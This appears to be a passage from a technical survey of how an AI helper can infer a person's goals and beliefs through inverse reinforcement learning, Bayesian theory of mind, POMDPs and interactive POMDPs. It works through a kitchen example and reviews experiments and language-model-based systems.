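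In support, Jara-Ettinger cites experiments with simple two-dimensional displays, in which Bayesian versions of the method gave much the same judgements as people about an agent's goals, beliefs, desires and helpfulness. This is good evidence that the method matches people's conclusions in simple scenes, but weaker evidence that people reach them by the same process. *Learning from other minds* also supports the general idea. It criticises research that treats other people merely as cues to where rewards are, and argues that even young children learn from others by using a model of how mental states cause actions.

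Jara-Ettinger also sees problems with the proposal. A single number for each state does not show where a reward comes from. Someone may like coffee only after eating, or like coffee with sugar but want neither on its own. An observer who has only a number for "coffee" cannot predict what that person will want in a new situation. The framework also assumes that everyone turns beliefs and desires into actions in the same way, whereas real observers allow for one friend being impatient and another forgetful. Researchers also disagree about the correspondence in the table, since some take the reward function to represent goals or intentions.

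A more important difference for helpers is that Jara-Ettinger's version infers both the reward and the world model, while the three algorithms above infer only the reward. They take the world model as given, and use the same model for the person's beliefs as for the world itself.

### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when the world model is right, behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. If every reward is zero, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Softmax choice mostly removes this problem, because someone who wants nothing would be expected to go left only half the time. Ten walks to the left in a row would have a probability of 0.001 if Ana wants nothing and 0.28 if she wants tea.

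Potential-based shaping is harder to remove. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward for going from s to s′ like this:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 10 at the left cupboard and 0 everywhere else. Ana gains an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 when she arrives there and loses 10 when she leaves. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. The extra rewards cancel in the same way for every state and every path. An Ana who loves arriving at the left cupboard and hates leaving it therefore behaves just like an Ana who only wants her drink, and a helper cannot tell them apart by watching. This does no harm as long as the helper plans with the same discount factor as Ana, because the same actions are then optimal under both rewards.

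### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a deeper ambiguity. People are irrational in systematic ways, so a helper has to infer both what someone wants and how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner. It takes in a reward function and puts out a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. Ana's walk to the left fits all of these:

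- She wants tea and plans well.
- She wants nothing, and would walk left whatever her rewards were.
- She looks no further than the present moment, and at each moment the thing she wants is to do exactly what she is doing.
- She wants to avoid tea, and always does the opposite of what would serve her.

More observation cannot help, because the helper already knows, by assumption, exactly what the person would do in every situation. If the helper cannot rule out any reward, then whatever it does, it will do at least half as badly as possible under some reward.

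Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. Any pair that fits must contain the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The second and third explanations add only a line or two of code to the policy, which puts them among the simplest available. The fourth is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple. A realistic account of a person's biases has to include facts such as how much more an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate than for wine. It will probably be longer than the silly explanations, although Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but do not prove it.

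Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that observers must share assumptions they did not get from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they include views about what is reasonable to do. The naive utility calculus makes some of these assumptions, such as that people prefer to avoid effort. Jara-Ettinger likewise thinks the method needs strong built-in expectations about the kinds of reward people have.

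The argument applies in full only to a helper that assumes nothing about the planner, but all three versions of the method above make an assumption about it, such as softmax choice.

The inferred reward therefore depends heavily on the designer's choice of planner, and behaviour alone cannot confirm that choice. Asking Ana what she wants helps a great deal in practice, but her answer is another action, and the helper has to assume that she means what she says.

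### How wrong a human model can be

Every built-in planner is wrong to some degree, so it matters which errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) worked this out for three common human models: perfect optimality, softmax choice, and maximum causal entropy. The third is a later refinement of Ziebart and colleagues' method, in which the person maximises reward plus a weighted bonus for unpredictability. The paper established when a helper with the wrong planner but unlimited data would still learn a reward whose best policies are correct, and when that reward would rank all policies correctly.

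| Human model | Finds the right best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | the model has no error | never |
| Softmax choice | the person's likeliest actions are the best ones | only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | only the weight on the bonus is wrong |

Softmax choice works well here even if people's mistakes don't follow the softmax formula, as long as they take the best action more often than any other in every situation. A false belief breaks this condition. If Ana wants coffee and has missed the swap, the best action is to walk right, but she will usually walk left.

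None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, on a scale from 0 (both rank all policies in the same order) to 1. However small the error in either quantity, there are some rewards for which the helper's inference is off by about 0.5 or more.

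Shaping explains why. With Φ at 10, visiting the left cupboard is neutral for someone with a discount factor of 0.9. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the loss on leaving counts as 9.5 instead of 9, so the visit is a net loss of 0.5. With Φ at 1,000, the net loss is 50, which outweighs any interest in tea. A small difference in discounting can therefore turn a harmless ambiguity into a large mistake.

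These worst cases depend on letting the reward be anything at all. A helper that considers only "wants tea" and "wants coffee" can't be confused by such strange rewards, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. The restriction works only if the person's real reward is one of those the helper considers.

They also show that tiny changes in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. This is less alarming than it sounds, because their scale ignores how strong a preference is. Someone who likes tea better by 0.01 goes left 50.25% of the time, and someone who likes coffee better by 0.01 goes left 49.75% of the time. On their scale, mistaking one person for the other is the largest possible error, though neither would much mind getting the wrong drink.

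### When Ana misses the swap

Suppose that Ana wants coffee and does not know about the swap. She walks left, where she last saw it. In the helper's decision process the tea is on the left, and the helper models Ana's planning as if she knew that too. The calculation is therefore the same as before. The helper assigns probability 0.88 to her wanting tea and hands her tea instead of coffee.

Treating Ana as more rational makes the error worse, raising the helper's confidence in "tea" to 0.98 when β = 2. If the helper waits instead, and she opens the door, sees the tea and turns back, it will correctly switch to "coffee". But it can explain her first few steps only as a random slip, so it still has no reason to tell her that the cupboards have changed. To have such a reason, it needs a model in which her path depends on what she has seen.

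## POMDPs: inferring what a person believes

A POMDP adds an account of perception to an ordinary decision process, so Ana's path depends on where she thinks the drinks are rather than where they actually are.

### The POMDP and its belief update

Researchers write a POMDP as a list of seven parts, ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ⟩. The states S, actions A, transition probabilities T, reward function R and discount factor γ are the same as in an ordinary Markov decision process. A POMDP adds Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive, such as "tea in the left cupboard" or "nothing in view", and O, which gives the probability of each observation in each state.

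The agent's belief b assigns a probability to every state. After the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o, its new belief is:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum covers every state s the agent might have been in and accounts for any changes in the world since then. Multiplying by O applies Bayes' rule to the new observation.

Suppose Ana leaves the kitchen certain that the coffee is in the left cupboard. She knows that her helper sometimes reorganises things, and puts the chance of a swap while she is out at 0.05, so her probability that the coffee is on the left falls to 0.95. She then hears cupboard doors from the hallway. Suppose she would hear that noise with probability 0.8 if there were a swap and 0.1 if there were not. Multiplying each possibility's probability by the chance of the noise gives 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for no swap and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04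 for a swap. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.70 that the coffee is still on the left. If she had heard nothing, it would have risen to 0.99. If she opens the left cupboard and sees tea, it falls to 0.

### From actions back to beliefs

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) propose that people understand one another by running such a model in reverse. Their Bayesian theory of mind describes an observer who assumes that other people perceive, update their beliefs and plan like a POMDP agent, and who asks which beliefs and wants would have led to the observed actions. For a single action, the calculation is:

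P(B, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

A stands for the action, D for the agent's desires, V for what she sees and S for the situation. B covers two beliefs, B₀ before she looks and B₁ afterwards.

The last factor is the observer's prior. Baker and colleagues spread it almost evenly over a grid of possible beliefs and desires. The other three follow the agent from perception to action:

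- P(V | S) is what the agent sees. In their experiments this is a matter of geometry: she sees everything in a direct line of sight, in any direction, and nothing behind a wall.
- P(B₁ | V, B₀) is how she updates her belief, using the formula above.
- P(A | B₁, D) is how she acts. She makes a softmax choice between plans, each step costs her a little, and she calculates the value of a plan from her belief and not from the true state.

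The result is a probability for every combination of belief and desire. For longer paths, the observer repeats the calculation at each step.

### Ana's kitchen with a false belief

To keep the sums short, suppose Ana either missed the swap and is sure the coffee is on the left, or noticed it and is sure the coffee is on the right. She was out of the kitchen at the time, so the helper assigns a probability of 0.9 to her having missed it and 0.1 to her having noticed it, perhaps through the doorway. As before, β is 1 and the two drinks are equally likely. Ana walks left.

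| Ana wants | The swap | Probability before | Probability of walking left | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Missed it | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Coffee | Noticed it | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Tea | Missed it | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Tea | Noticed it | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The two coffee rows add up to 0.80, so the new helper thinks Ana probably wants coffee. After watching the same steps, the helper that assumed she could see the true state gave coffee a probability of only 0.12 and would have handed her tea. The new helper also has a reason to speak, since it is 79% sure that she wants coffee and is walking to the wrong cupboard.

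The answer depends heavily on the 0.9. At 0.5, her steps would be no evidence about the drink, as in the one-step model, and below 0.5 they would be evidence for tea.

Her steps leave the probability that she missed the swap at 0.79 + 0.11 = 0.9. She would walk left if she wanted coffee and missed the swap, or if she wanted tea and noticed it, and the helper had no idea which drink she wanted. Everything it knows about her belief therefore comes from where she was during the swap. In the one-step model, someone had to turn that fact into a probability by hand, but here the perception and updating factors are used to compute it.

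### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this calculation. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, while a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns round and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it never appears in the scene.

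In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool watched short animations of this kind and rated how much the agent liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The scenarios varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenarios and excluded five in which no rational agent would have taken the path shown, so the experiment does not test the model on irrational behaviour.

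The second experiment had 176 online participants, who knew that the agent preferred an Afghan food cart to a Burmese one, and both to a Colombian one, but could not see where the carts were. The Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. Participants saw the agent's path and judged how likely each of the six possible arrangements of the carts was. In one case, the agent looks into the north hall, goes to the west hall, then returns north to eat. Most people infer that the Burmese cart is in the north and that the Afghan cart is in the west but closed. If the agent had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to look for the Afghan one in the east.

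Baker and colleagues compared their model with three rivals. TrueBelief assumes that the agent always knows the true state, as the helper in the previous section did. NoCost assumes that walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic ignores mental states and predicts people's ratings directly from how the agent moves towards or away from each place. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match:

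| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief was bound to fail at inferring beliefs, but it also did worse at inferring desires, because an observer who gets someone's beliefs wrong will misread what they want. NoCost shows why a model needs to account for effort. If walking took no effort, a detour behind the building would be no evidence that the student expected to find anything there.

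MotionHeuristic predicted beliefs in the first experiment as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, and that it needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second. Even so, a helper that only had to guess beliefs in scenes like these could do so without a model of the mind. The case for the full model is that it does well at all three tasks with the same machinery.

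The model also predicts desires less precisely than the 0.91 correlation suggests. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and people's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios barely correlated with those ratings (0.07). The correlation was 0.28 for belief ratings, which varied more with the details of the scene.

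### Looking, pausing and turning back

The helper learned nothing about Ana's belief from her first steps, but it will learn something from what she does after she opens the left cupboard and sees the tea. If she turns back, she almost certainly wants coffee, and the probability that she had missed the swap rises from 0.9 to 0.99, because she would have had little reason to go left if she had noticed it. If she takes the tea, the probability falls to 0.55, because someone who wants tea and has missed the swap would usually have gone right. In both cases she now knows what is in the cupboard, so the helper can infer what she wants from her second action, and use that to infer what she believed when she set off.

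Looking is informative partly because it takes effort. Suppose the student gets a utility of 6 from Korean food and 10 from Mexican food. Walking to the far spot lowers his utility by 1, walking back lowers it by another 1, and he gives probability p to the Mexican truck being there. His expected utility from going to look is 9p + 4(1 − p), compared with 6 from eating at the Korean truck immediately, so looking is the better choice only if p is above 0.4. If his utility from Mexican food is 16, the threshold falls to about 0.18. The detour therefore shows that he either expected the Mexican truck or wanted it badly, the same ambiguity as in a single choice. If he then turns back, he must prefer Korean food to Lebanese, so he was not hoping to find the Lebanese truck.

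When people in the experiment saw the student go straight to the Korean truck, they could not tell how much he liked the other two. If he checked the far spot and found it empty, they could tell that he had hoped for something else, but not whether it was Lebanese or Mexican food.

A pause is similar but weaker evidence. In some animations the agent stops for one frame when the far spot comes into view, and then the animation ends. If the Lebanese truck is in the spot, the pause is slight evidence, in both people's judgments and the model's, that he was hoping for something else. If the spot is empty, the pause doesn't help show which truck he wanted, because he would be disappointed in any case.

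In the model, the student looks because what he sees may lead him to a better lunch, and he has no separate goal of finding things out. Baker and colleagues concede that people do recognise such goals in others, and that they might say he went round the building "to see what was there".

### What the planning costs

A policy for an ordinary decision process needs one entry for each state, but a POMDP policy has to cover every possible belief. With two arrangements of the cupboards, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1. In the kitchen with ten objects and ten places, a belief is a list of ten billion probabilities, one for each arrangement.

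Finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method for any of these hardest problems. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether some plan achieves a given expected reward. Discounting makes approximation possible because rewards in the distant future hardly count.

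These are worst cases, and Baker and colleagues note that approximate solvers can handle problems with millions of states. Their own scenes were far smaller, but they still used approximations. An observer also has to solve the planning problem many times. For the second experiment, Baker and colleagues computed a plan for every combination of the agent's possible starting beliefs and 24 possible worlds (six arrangements of the carts, with each of two carts either open or closed).

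Designers can store far fewer numbers by keeping a separate belief about each object, as *MMToM-QA* does. Ten objects in ten places then need only 100 numbers. However, the model can no longer represent a person who is sure that the cups and saucers are together but does not know where.

Somebody also has to write the model down, and more computing power does not help with that. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) says that inverse planning needs rules for how the world changes, the structure of people's utilities, and the probabilities of their actions. It warns that accuracy can drop when real behaviour breaks these assumptions. If the designer of Ana's helper left out the possibility that she came in for a spoon, the helper would have to interpret her steps as an attempt to get tea or coffee.

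### Language models as model builders

Since about 2024, researchers have used language models to do much of this writing. *Who Knows What* (2026) traces how the language model's role grew from only estimating how likely an action is to also choosing the mental variables.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes one of the simpler designs. A language model proposes 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes. At each step, it estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis, and the system then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic.

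Gelpí and colleagues tested their system on a restaurant version of the food-truck problem. A person walks towards a Japanese restaurant that is out of sight, turns back when it comes into view, and eats at a Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The system gave that hypothesis a probability of 48%, while GPT-4o, the language model it uses, gave it 1% when asked directly. If the Japanese restaurant was open, the same route no longer fits that ranking, and the system's probability for it fell to 0.3%. Across ten routes, the system's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian model. The study did not collect human judgements on this task.

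Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, also leave the choice of variables to the language model. AutoToM starts with the simplest model that could answer a question and works out the probabilities. It then gives the model a score:

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − (a small charge for each mental variable)

AutoToM measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 0.693 for an even choice between two. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds a variable, such as the person's goal, or considers an earlier step of the story, and tries again.

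In one story, a florist called Kavya picks out fresh roses for a bouquet. A monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she then starts arranging them. The question is whether she thinks they are fresh. AutoToM's first model contained only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed. It gave each answer a probability of 0.5 because it was unclear whether she had seen the damage. AutoToM then added her goal and her action. She wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, so she probably thinks they are fresh.

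Across five benchmarks, AutoToM answered 80.9% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o, which AutoToM uses to make its estimates, scored 63.4% on its own. A version with hand-specified models scored 82.7%, so building the models automatically lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues made AutoToM use a POMDP for every question, it still did well on stories about people searching for objects, but it did worse on other stories and needed much more computation. For questions about what one person thinks another thinks, AutoToM can use an interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state includes another agent's beliefs.

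The scoring rule rewards a model for being confident even when it is wrong. Suppose the language model first proposed a model that left out Ana's belief. That model would give tea a probability of 0.88, with an entropy of 0.37. In the florist example, the search stops as soon as the score is above −0.693, so AutoToM would accept this model without checking whether Ana had missed the swap. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes overlooks a relevant mental variable, proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question, or misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

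A third system tries to improve the probabilities themselves. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, point out that large language models encode a lot of information about the world but are poor at predicting a person's next small action in a particular home. They trained a small model on simulated household behaviour and used it to correct a large one. If training has raised the small model's probability for "open the cabinet" from 0.1 to 0.3, the system triples the large model's probability for that action, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1.

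On *MMToM-QA*, whose videos and descriptions show someone looking for things in a flat, this system scored 81.3%. The previous best was 76.7%, and people scored 93.0%. Without the small model's corrections, the large model scored 69.4% using the same inference method. The full system's accuracy stayed at about 80% when Zhang and colleagues moved the scenes to settings such as a medieval castle and outer space.

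False beliefs remain difficult for some of these systems. On the *MMToM-QA* questions about the goal of a person who has a false belief, Gelpí and colleagues' system, using GPT-4 and only the text, scored 46.6%, barely more than the 42.7% GPT-4 scored by itself. People given the same text scored 76.7%. The planner with the corrected probabilities scored 75.5%, so the weakness is not inherent in the method. A system described as Bayesian can still give wrong answers if its language model estimates actions from the true state instead of the person's belief.

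The language models in these tests are now old, but newer ones also benefit from working through the steps of perception, belief and action, as Qian and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. All these benchmarks consist of questions with fixed answers, while a helper has to keep up with a person who is moving.

Speed is a serious problem because each update can require many calls to a language model. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) left AutoToM out of their tests of live assistance because it was too slow, even though several of them had helped create it. Their own system learns to give the answer without doing the inference. Other designers keep the inference but limit the hypotheses it considers. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) builds a structure with a person who sees it from a different side. For each structure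 the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what they would do and compares this with what they did.

### Beliefs that come from other people

Ana might also learn about the swap from a note on the kitchen door or from a housemate who is often mistaken. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) object that Bayesian theory of mind generally takes beliefs as given and neglects how they form. They argue that a belief depends on what a person came across, in what order, from whom, and how credible the source was. In their example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she has only the label to go on, she will think the bag contains chocolate, but not if a friend she trusts has already told her that it contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label.

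Baker and colleagues' 2017 model has an updating factor that derives each new belief from an earlier one and a percept, so it does not take beliefs as given. Gurney and Marsella compare their theory with earlier versions, from 2009 and 2011. The mathematics does not restrict percepts to things a person sees, and the observation probabilities can represent how credible a source is. Suppose Sam starts with no idea whether a bag contains popcorn or chocolate. The bag is labelled chocolate, and labels are right 95% of the time. Her friend, who is right 99% of the time, tells her it contains popcorn. The product for popcorn is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 and for chocolate 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so she should believe with probability 0.84 that the bag contains popcorn. The friend's advice to ignore the label would raise this probability further, but to include that advice a designer has to add the label's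 reliability to the hidden state.

The effect of message order is harder to model. A POMDP agent updates its belief by multiplication, so with an unchanging bag it reaches the same belief whichever message comes first. Order matters only if the world can change between messages. If Ana's housemate told her yesterday that the coffee was on the left, and today's note puts it on the right, both may have been correct at the time. Gurney and Marsella predict that order also affects belief when Sam trusts two conflicting sources about equally. If people do behave this way, the standard update cannot explain it.

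The objection therefore applies more to how researchers use these models than to the belief update. In the food-truck experiments, the agent perceives only what is in its line of sight, and initial beliefs come from an even grid rather than anyone's history. A helper whose user learns mostly from messages and conversations would need an observation probability for every source, which Baker and colleagues' method does not provide.

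Gurney and Marsella's alternative does not provide them either. Their observer builds candidate accounts of what Sam believes, each of which has to be consistent with the ordered list of things she has encountered. Each account is a graph that links people, information and beliefs. The observer scores how well each one fits Sam's behaviour, with f between 0 and 1, and builds up confidence as it goes. In their computer simulation the formula is:

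C = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × …

The observer stops when C is high enough or when it has tried as many candidates as its level of sophistication allows. It then adopts the candidate that fits best, unless C is still too low. In that case, it rejects the result and gives less weight in future to the relationships that the failed candidates relied on.

The simulation output "popcorn" as Sam's belief if it marked the friend as trusted or discounted the label, and "chocolate" otherwise. It had no participants, so it checks whether the theory is consistent but provides no evidence about people. The trust level, 0.90, was an input. The scoring also ignored order, so the simulation does not test the theory's most distinctive claim.

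The confidence formula has a further drawback for a helper. Two candidate accounts that each fit with a score of 0.88 give C = 0.986, even if Ana wants tea in one and coffee in the other. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that high confidence shows only that the behaviour makes sense, not that the chosen account is right. To decide which drink to fetch, a helper needs to know how much more likely one account is than the other, which it can calculate using Bayes' rule. Gurney and Marsella also suggest combining the approaches by passing the beliefs inferred with their theory to a Bayesian model that infers goals.

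Their graphs do capture the difference between a false belief and no belief, which a standard POMDP cannot represent. Suppose a drawer holds a jar of better coffee that Ana has never heard of. In a POMDP that includes the jar, Ana must assign some probability to its being in the drawer. If that probability is low, the model treats her as someone who has considered the drawer and thinks it isn't worth opening, and predicts that she would look there if she wanted good coffee badly enough. In fact she would never look, however much she wanted it, because the idea has not occurred to her.

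## Interactive POMDPs: beliefs about beliefs

In the examples so far, the helper models Ana, but its model leaves out what she thinks about the helper. Real users form beliefs about what a helper knows and when it would speak up, and they act on those beliefs. An interactive POMDP can represent these beliefs and how they affect what users do.

### What Ana learns from silence

Suppose Ana wants coffee and is 90% sure it is in the left cupboard, but it is in the right one. She thinks the helper knows where the coffee is and has an 80% chance of speaking up if she is wrong. She stands in the middle of the kitchen, facing the left cupboard, and the helper says nothing.

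If the coffee were on the left, the helper would have no reason to speak, so she would expect silence with probability 1. If it were on the right, she would expect silence with probability 0.2. Multiplying these probabilities by her prior beliefs gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for left and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for right, so the silence raises her false belief from 0.9 to 0.98.

That can change what she does. With the same penalties for walking as earlier, setting off the wrong way leaves her 2 worse off. Before the silence, her expected loss from walking left is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so she should ask the helper if the effort of asking leaves her 0.1 worse off. After the silence, her expected loss from walking left is 0.04, so she should walk without asking.

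Now suppose the helper's designer wants it to interrupt as little as possible. If the helper's model of Ana leaves out her view of the helper, it predicts that her belief will stay at 0.9 and that she will ask, so it waits. She never asks, because its waiting has removed her doubt. Only a helper that models what Ana thinks about it can foresee this and speak first.

The size of the effect depends on what she expects of the helper:

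| Her probability that the helper would correct a mistake | Her belief in "left" after silence | Expected loss from walking left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.11 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.04 | Walk |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Walk |

A user who thinks the helper is a device that never speaks first learns nothing from its silence. But the more a user trusts the helper to correct her, the more its silence misleads her when she is wrong, whether that silence is accidental or deliberate.

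### A hidden state with another agent in it

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, set out the general method, which they first published in 2005. In an ordinary POMDP, the hidden state describes only the world. In an interactive POMDP, it is a pair made up of a state of the world and a model of the other agent:

IS = S × M

For Ana's helper, one such pair might combine the state "the coffee is on the right" with the model "Ana wants coffee, is 0.9 sure it is on the left, and expects the helper to correct her". The helper's belief assigns a probability to every pair. The other parts are the same as in a POMDP, except that the transitions, observations and rewards depend on both agents' actions.

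A model of the other agent can be intentional or subintentional. An intentional model consists of the agent's beliefs and what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call its frame, which covers its possible actions, its senses, its rewards and how it thinks the world works. A subintentional model is a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's actions without representing its beliefs or wants. Ana's assumption that the helper corrects 80% of mistakes is subintentional.

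The framework also assumes that no agent can directly observe or alter another agent's model. The helper can therefore change Ana's beliefs only by doing something she can perceive. Saying nothing counts, because "the helper did not speak" is one of the observations Ana can receive.

### Levels 0, 1 and 2

Ana may think about the helper, which models Ana thinking about the helper, and so on without end. No computer can handle the endless version exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the models up from the bottom and stop at a chosen level:

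- **Level 0:** the agent has beliefs only about the world, and treats anything others do as random change. Ana was at this level when she gave a swap a probability of 0.05.
- **Level 1:** the agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. The helper that worked out Ana had missed the swap was at level 1. So is an Ana who expects a correction 80% of the time, because a simple rule counts as a level-0 model.
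- **Level 2:** the agent has beliefs about the world and about level-1 models of the other agent. The helper that foresees the effect of its own silence is at this level.

A level-2 helper can therefore represent Ana's second-order beliefs, such as where she thinks the helper thinks the coffee is. Children need the same ability to say where Ayla thinks Murat will look for his chocolate.

An agent that stops at any finite level may fail to predict a more sophisticated one. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept this limitation and have each agent choose the best response to what it expects the other to do. Game theorists more often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. But many situations have several equilibria, and an agent can know all of them without knowing which one its partner has in mind.

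### The nested belief update

Write h for the helper and u for the user. After the helper takes an action and receives an observation, its new belief is:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(aᵤ | m) × T(s′ | s, aₕ, aᵤ) × Oₕ(oₕ | s′, aₕ, aᵤ) × Oᵤ(oᵤ | s′, aₕ, aᵤ)

The sum covers every earlier state s and model m, every action aᵤ the user might have taken, and every observation oᵤ that would have turned the model m into m′. The factors after b(s, m) do the following:

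1. P(aᵤ | m) predicts what the user did. To find it, the helper has to solve her planning problem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that she always picks one of her best actions, but a designer can use softmax choice instead.
2. T predicts how the two actions together changed the world.
3. Oₕ accounts for what the helper observed, as in an ordinary POMDP.
4. Oᵤ accounts for what the user observed. The helper cannot know this, so it considers each possibility and works out how her belief would change. At level 2 her belief is partly about the helper, so this step contains another complete nested update.

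Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game in which two agents face two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. An agent can open a door or, for a penalty of 1, listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. It may also hear a creak if the other agent opens a door. Silence indicates with 90% accuracy that the other agent only listened. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so earlier growls no longer help locate it.

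Suppose the first agent has no idea where the tiger is and knows that the second has none either. It predicts that the second agent will listen. It listens too, and hears a growl on the left and no creak, so it now gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left. It does not know what the second agent heard, but it can use its belief about the tiger's position to calculate a probability of 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745 that the second agent also heard a growl on the left. If so, the second agent also gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left.

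Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this level-1 agent with one that treats the other's actions as fixed noise. With one step left, the level-1 agent did no better. With two steps left, it did better because the other agent behaves differently as the end approaches. With three, it also gained from tracking the other's beliefs. In one situation, it predicted that the other would listen with probability 0.97, while the simpler agent assumed 0.8.

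### Why each level costs more

If the helper considers M possible models at each level, it has to solve roughly M^l POMDPs for a level-l problem. With ten models, that is ten POMDPs at level 1, a hundred at level 2 and a thousand at level 3, and each one can be very hard to solve.

The number of models also grows over time, because the helper doesn't know what the user has just seen and has to split each model into one version for every observation she might have received. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) gives the upper limit after each step as the number of models times the number of actions times the number of observations. Even if every model recommends only one action, six possible observations can turn 50 models into 300 after one step and 10,800 after three.

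Beliefs become difficult to store from level 2 upwards. Ana's level-0 belief about the coffee is a single number between 0 and 1. A level-1 belief about her is a curve showing how likely each of those numbers is. A level-2 belief has to assign probabilities to curves, which can have any shape, so no fixed list of numbers can describe them all. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) proves that such a belief cannot assign a probability to every possible lower-level belief. In practice, designers choose a limited set of models and ignore the rest.

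### Particle filters, merged models and tree search

A particle filter replaces a probability distribution with a sample of specific possibilities, called particles. In Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's version, each particle contains a state of the world and a model of the other agent. The program predicts that agent's action, moves the particle forward in time, and gives it more weight if it fits the new observation. The program then draws a new sample, in which particles with more weight appear more often.

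At level 2, the other agent's belief is itself a set of particles, so the program has to run a complete filter inside each outer particle. A thousand particles at each level make a million. On Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's Pentium IV, one update in the tiger game took 0.33 seconds at level 1 and 11 minutes 41 seconds at level 2. Their older grid method took 77 minutes at level 2. A modern machine would be much faster, but going up a level would still multiply the work. They could guarantee a limit on the error only at level 1, because at deeper levels a tiny error in the other agent's estimated belief can change its predicted action completely.

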